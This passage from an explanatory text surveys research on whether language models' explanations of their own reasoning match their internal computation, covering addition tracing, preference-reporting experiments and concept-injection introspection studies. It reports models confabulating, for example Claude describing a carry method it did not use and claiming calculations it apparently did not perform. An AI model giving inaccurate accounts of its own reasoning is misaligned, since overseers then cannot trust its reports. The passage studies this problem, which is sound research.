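- The other path found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method.

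The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding. Those explanations resemble the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson thought people draw on when explaining their own behavior.

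The question was also ambiguous. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" about a sum may just want to see a method that works, and the school method does give 95. Like Bortolotti's shopper Swati, the model may have been answering a request for a justification. A reader who takes its explanation as a report of how it computed the sum will still be misled.

The researchers also checked that the last-digit path affects what the model writes. The same features were active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

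It is harder to show that a calculation did not happen. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers could find no trace of a calculation. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step that Claude described. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the cosine calculation could have happened in a part it doesn't capture.

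Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work to analyze. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by manipulating it. The models may add differently, or the two methods may describe similar computations in different terms. The addition case is good evidence that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

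### A model that learned to report its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues looked for internal differences between models that describe themselves accurately and models that do not. They used Plunkett and colleagues' method of giving a model hidden preferences through examples of choices, but applied it to Qwen3-32B, an open model whose internals they could inspect. They never trained it to report the preferences.

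They compared the model at two points in its training. The figures are correlations, averaged over 100 fictional characters.

| Training step | Choices and trained preferences | Self-reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model could already choose a washing machine for the character Gregor Samsa much as the researchers intended, but it described his preferences poorly. By step 3,000, its choices were slightly better and its reports were vastly better. Smaller models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to make the choices but not to report the preferences. The two smallest models' reports tended to contradict their choices, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

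The model gave these reports without writing out any reasoning first. In a single run where the researchers let it reason, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, so even the early version may have been able to work out its preferences by reasoning first.

### Where the preferences were stored

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B), each of which passes its results to the next. Atkinson and colleagues left Qwen3-32B's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to every layer. This let them use layer ablation, which here means removing the adapter from some layers to see what the model lost.

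They removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from the first layer in one series of tests and from the last in another, and recorded how closely the model's choices and reports still matched the trained preferences. In the step-3,000 version, the match changed five or six layers earlier than in the step-1,000 version. The researchers infer that the preferences had shifted to earlier layers during training. They hypothesize that later layers can already put information into words, but only if it reaches them in time.

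To test this, the researchers controlled where a model could store its preferences. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, had reported its preferences badly when they trained an adapter on every layer. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and left the rest unchanged, the reports became much more accurate. When they trained only the later layers, the reports were unrelated to the model's choices or tended to contradict them, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights.

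Layer freezing is stronger evidence than layer ablation because the researchers chose which layers training could change. But freezing the later layers also protects whatever they do to produce a report, which training only on choices might have damaged. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from one based on where the training changes were made. The researchers also found the early-layer pattern in an accurate version of Gemma 4 31B, although its reports did not lag behind its choices during training.

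### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether a model's choices and self-reports depend on the same internal parts. They built 32 pairs of models. One model in each pair started from the step-1,000 version and the other from the step-3,000 version, and both received the same brief training on one new character. All 64 models' choices closely matched their character's preferences. The correlation between self-reports and choices was above 0.9 for models built from the step-3,000 version and below 0.3 for those built from the step-1,000 version.

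The brief training went into a second, smaller adapter. To find out which parts of it matter, the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if each part were switched off, without needing a separate run for every part. They turned the adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and calculated how sensitive the output was to each part along the way. This gave every part one score for its importance to choosing and another for its importance to reporting.

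They compared the two sets of scores with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of (choosing score × reporting score) / √(sum of squared choosing scores × sum of squared reporting scores)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with choosing scores of 4, 1 and 0. If the reporting scores are 4, 0 and 1, the similarity is 16/17, or 0.94, because both tasks rely mainly on the first part. If the reporting scores are 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is 1/17, or 0.06.

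The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Layer 38 was the most important layer for reporting in both groups. For choosing, the most important layer was also 38 in the accurate reporters, but it was 49 in the inaccurate ones. This fits the idea that the inaccurate reporters' preferences took effect too late to inform their reports.

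Because the scores are estimates, the researchers also switched parts on and off directly. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is evidence of grounding, because if the same weights produce both the choice and the report, changing the preference stored in them should change both. The test also doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it would work on one in a language the researchers don't know.

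In this comparison, every accurate reporter started from the step-3,000 version and every inaccurate one from the step-1,000 version, so any other difference between those versions could have contributed to the gap. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in another analysis by comparing 100 characters within the step-1,000 version, which described some characters' preferences much better than others. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.006 to 0.375).

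The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the test is not reliable enough to certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues say a low score is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. They suggest a model that reports accurately but scores low might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but do not come from the process they describe.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

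Another way to test grounding is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by injecting concepts into several versions of Claude. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

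Injecting a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, an effect called steering, so a mention of bread would be weak evidence that the model had detected the injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never reported an injected thought.

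Lindsey also tested several other explanations:

- Injection might make the model say yes to anything. But it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions where the correct answer was no.
- Any disturbance might be enough. But the model noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were stronger.
- The model might claim to notice a thought only as a way to start talking about bread. But it still reported 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing.

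The control with random patterns may not be a fair comparison if researchers match only the size of the patterns. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two patterns of equal size can disrupt a model's processing to different degrees.

Claude's reports also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Successful replies included details that nobody could verify, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

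Lindsey also ran an experiment similar to swapping a person's choice. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, wrote in an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Injecting the pattern only after the answer did not have this effect, and the pattern for a different word had less effect.

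The model's claim to have meant the word therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text of the conversation. That part of the reply was grounded, even though Lindsey had planted the activity. But the reason the model gave for thinking of the word was confabulated, because the actual cause was Lindsey's intervention. So evidence that one part of a self-explanation is grounded doesn't show that the rest is.

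### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Other researchers have since repeated the injection experiment with open models, and most found that models detect an injection more often than they can name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 14% of the concepts correctly. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

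Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. On their account, the model does detect that something is unusual, then fills in the content with a common, concrete word. Models may differ in this respect, however. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than steering alone would explain. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, detected 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts.

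Some of the models' apparent noticing of injected thoughts is a bias towards saying yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias explained the whole effect in small open models. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, strong injections also led Qwen to say that it felt as though it had hands (29% of the time) and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). But at the same settings it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't explain all of its reports.

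Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that the models may be detecting that something is odd without monitoring their internal states in particular. They told each model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, and injected nothing. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought anyway. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, the models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

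A newer test is harder to pass by saying yes or noticing that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* inserted a concept into three models' activity at one of ten positions in a prompt, or inserted nothing, and asked the models which position it had altered. On average they named the right position 44–66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The study selected the concepts that each model located best, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general. One model also named a position in more than a third of the trials where nothing had changed.

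The researchers then traced the reports to a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Resetting 32 heads in the middle layers could stop a model from reporting a change. Redirecting one or two heads in a later layer to a different position usually made the model name that position instead. This is unusually direct evidence that the reports were grounded in internal signals, because they changed when the researchers altered those signals.

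Training can make these reports more or less reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, before it was trained as an assistant, claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after DPO, a form of training on preference labels. But when the researchers disabled the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Gemma had apparently been denying many injections that registered in its internal activity, so a model's denial is weak evidence that nothing happened.

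### What a test of an ordinary explanation would need

The injection experiments test whether a model can report a pattern that researchers planted, not whether it can explain why it chose one answer over another. Atkinson and colleagues studied choices, but each preference was a simple sum of five weights, and they could isolate what the model had newly learned in a small adapter. By contrast, an LLM judge that calls a response "more accurate" may draw on anything the whole model has learned.

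To check the judge's stated reason against its internal activity, researchers would first have to find the activity that represents each response's accuracy and length. They could then alter one at a time and see whether the verdict and the explanation changed. If weakening the signal for length reversed the verdict but the judge still cited accuracy, the explanation would have left out a cause. If weakening the signal for accuracy changed both the verdict and the explanation, that would be evidence that the stated reason had affected the verdict.

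No published study appears to have done this for an explanation that a model gave in ordinary use. The result would also depend on identifying the right signals, and Lindsey acknowledges that even the pattern for a single word may have other meanings for the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of these methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious safety problems.

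To test whether length affects a judge's ratings, it is easier to have the judge compare concise and padded versions of a response than to examine its internals, which most users of commercial models cannot access. Examining the internals would be more valuable when changing the prompt cannot settle the question, for example when the behaviour is too rare to observe or when a model makes a claim about its own reasoning.
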